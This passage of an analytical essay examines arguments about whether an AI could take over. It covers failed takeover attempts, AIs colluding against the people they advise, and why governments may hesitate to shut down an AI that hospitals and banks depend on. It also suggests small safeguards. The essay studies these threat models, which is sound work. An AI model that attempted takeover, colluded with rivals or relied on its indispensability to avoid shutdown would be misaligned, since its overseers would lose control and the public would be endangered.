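The agent cannot rehearse the move against its real opponents or recover from a serious mistake by looking again and replanning. An AI that was doing well by lawful means would have a high $B$, and the risk of losing all of that should make it cautious.

But a low chance of success doesn't rule out an attempt. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the AI judges its chances fairly well, but an AI that picks the most promising of many uncertain plans will tend to overrate that plan, as the ministry did when it chose the lowest cost estimate. The AI could therefore try a takeover that is likely to fail, and a failed attempt might still do enormous harm.

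The plan is also shorter if people have already given the agent control of much of what it would need, because fewer steps remain and it has fewer reactions to predict. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for an AI that starts with nothing, and it weakens as people give the AI more responsibilities.

The first AIs able to attempt something dangerous may also be worse at planning than at other tasks, such as writing code. The tests of military planning and of vending machines both found weaknesses in planning. Early agents might therefore make few long plans, or act on bad ones. People would then have a chance to learn from the failures, if they were small. But this weakness offers little long-term reassurance, because agents have been completing longer tasks each year, though mostly in software.

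### Opponents who cannot predict either

If nobody can model the social world well, governments and companies can't either. An agent competing with them needs only a better model than theirs, or a faster response when both are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can predict exactly what a system will do. Lee agrees and concludes that an AI could not predict other complex systems. But by the same reasoning, people could not reliably predict the AI.

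Lee answers that people will have AI too. A weak chess player who copies the moves of the same program as his opponent has about an even chance. Lee therefore thinks the important question is whether the best AI will become much smarter than people advised by the second-best. He expects rival companies to catch up within months. That seems reasonable, but a close rival helps only if it is loyal to the people it advises. AIs meant to compete may collude instead, as in Anthropic's pricing game.

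Lee also points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win the Second World War without gaining political power, while less brilliant leaders stayed in charge because they controlled the resources. The comparison is useful, but each scientist worked on only a few projects for one government, and there is little sign that either wanted to rule. An AI that worked for thousands of companies at once would have access to far more of the resources those companies controlled.

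The Hayekian version of the critique also proves less than its defenders want. As Hayek argued, Soviet planners lacked the knowledge they needed, and the economy suffered as a result. But the Communist Party still held power for about seventy years. It did not need to know everything its citizens knew, because nobody else was organized well enough to remove it.

People who want to remove an AI may have the same difficulty organizing. MIRI recounts that after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary minute of dimmed lights. A government facing a dangerous AI would have a much better reason to act, but it would have to act before everyone agreed that the danger was real. Shutting down a system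 that hospitals and banks depend on is a large step with uncertain results. If the government waits, the evidence may improve while a shutdown becomes more damaging.

Small steps could help people here as well. The hospital's doctors could write down their own diagnoses before they see the AI's. This would take time but cause no deaths, and after a year the hospital would have a record of how well its doctors diagnose without the AI.
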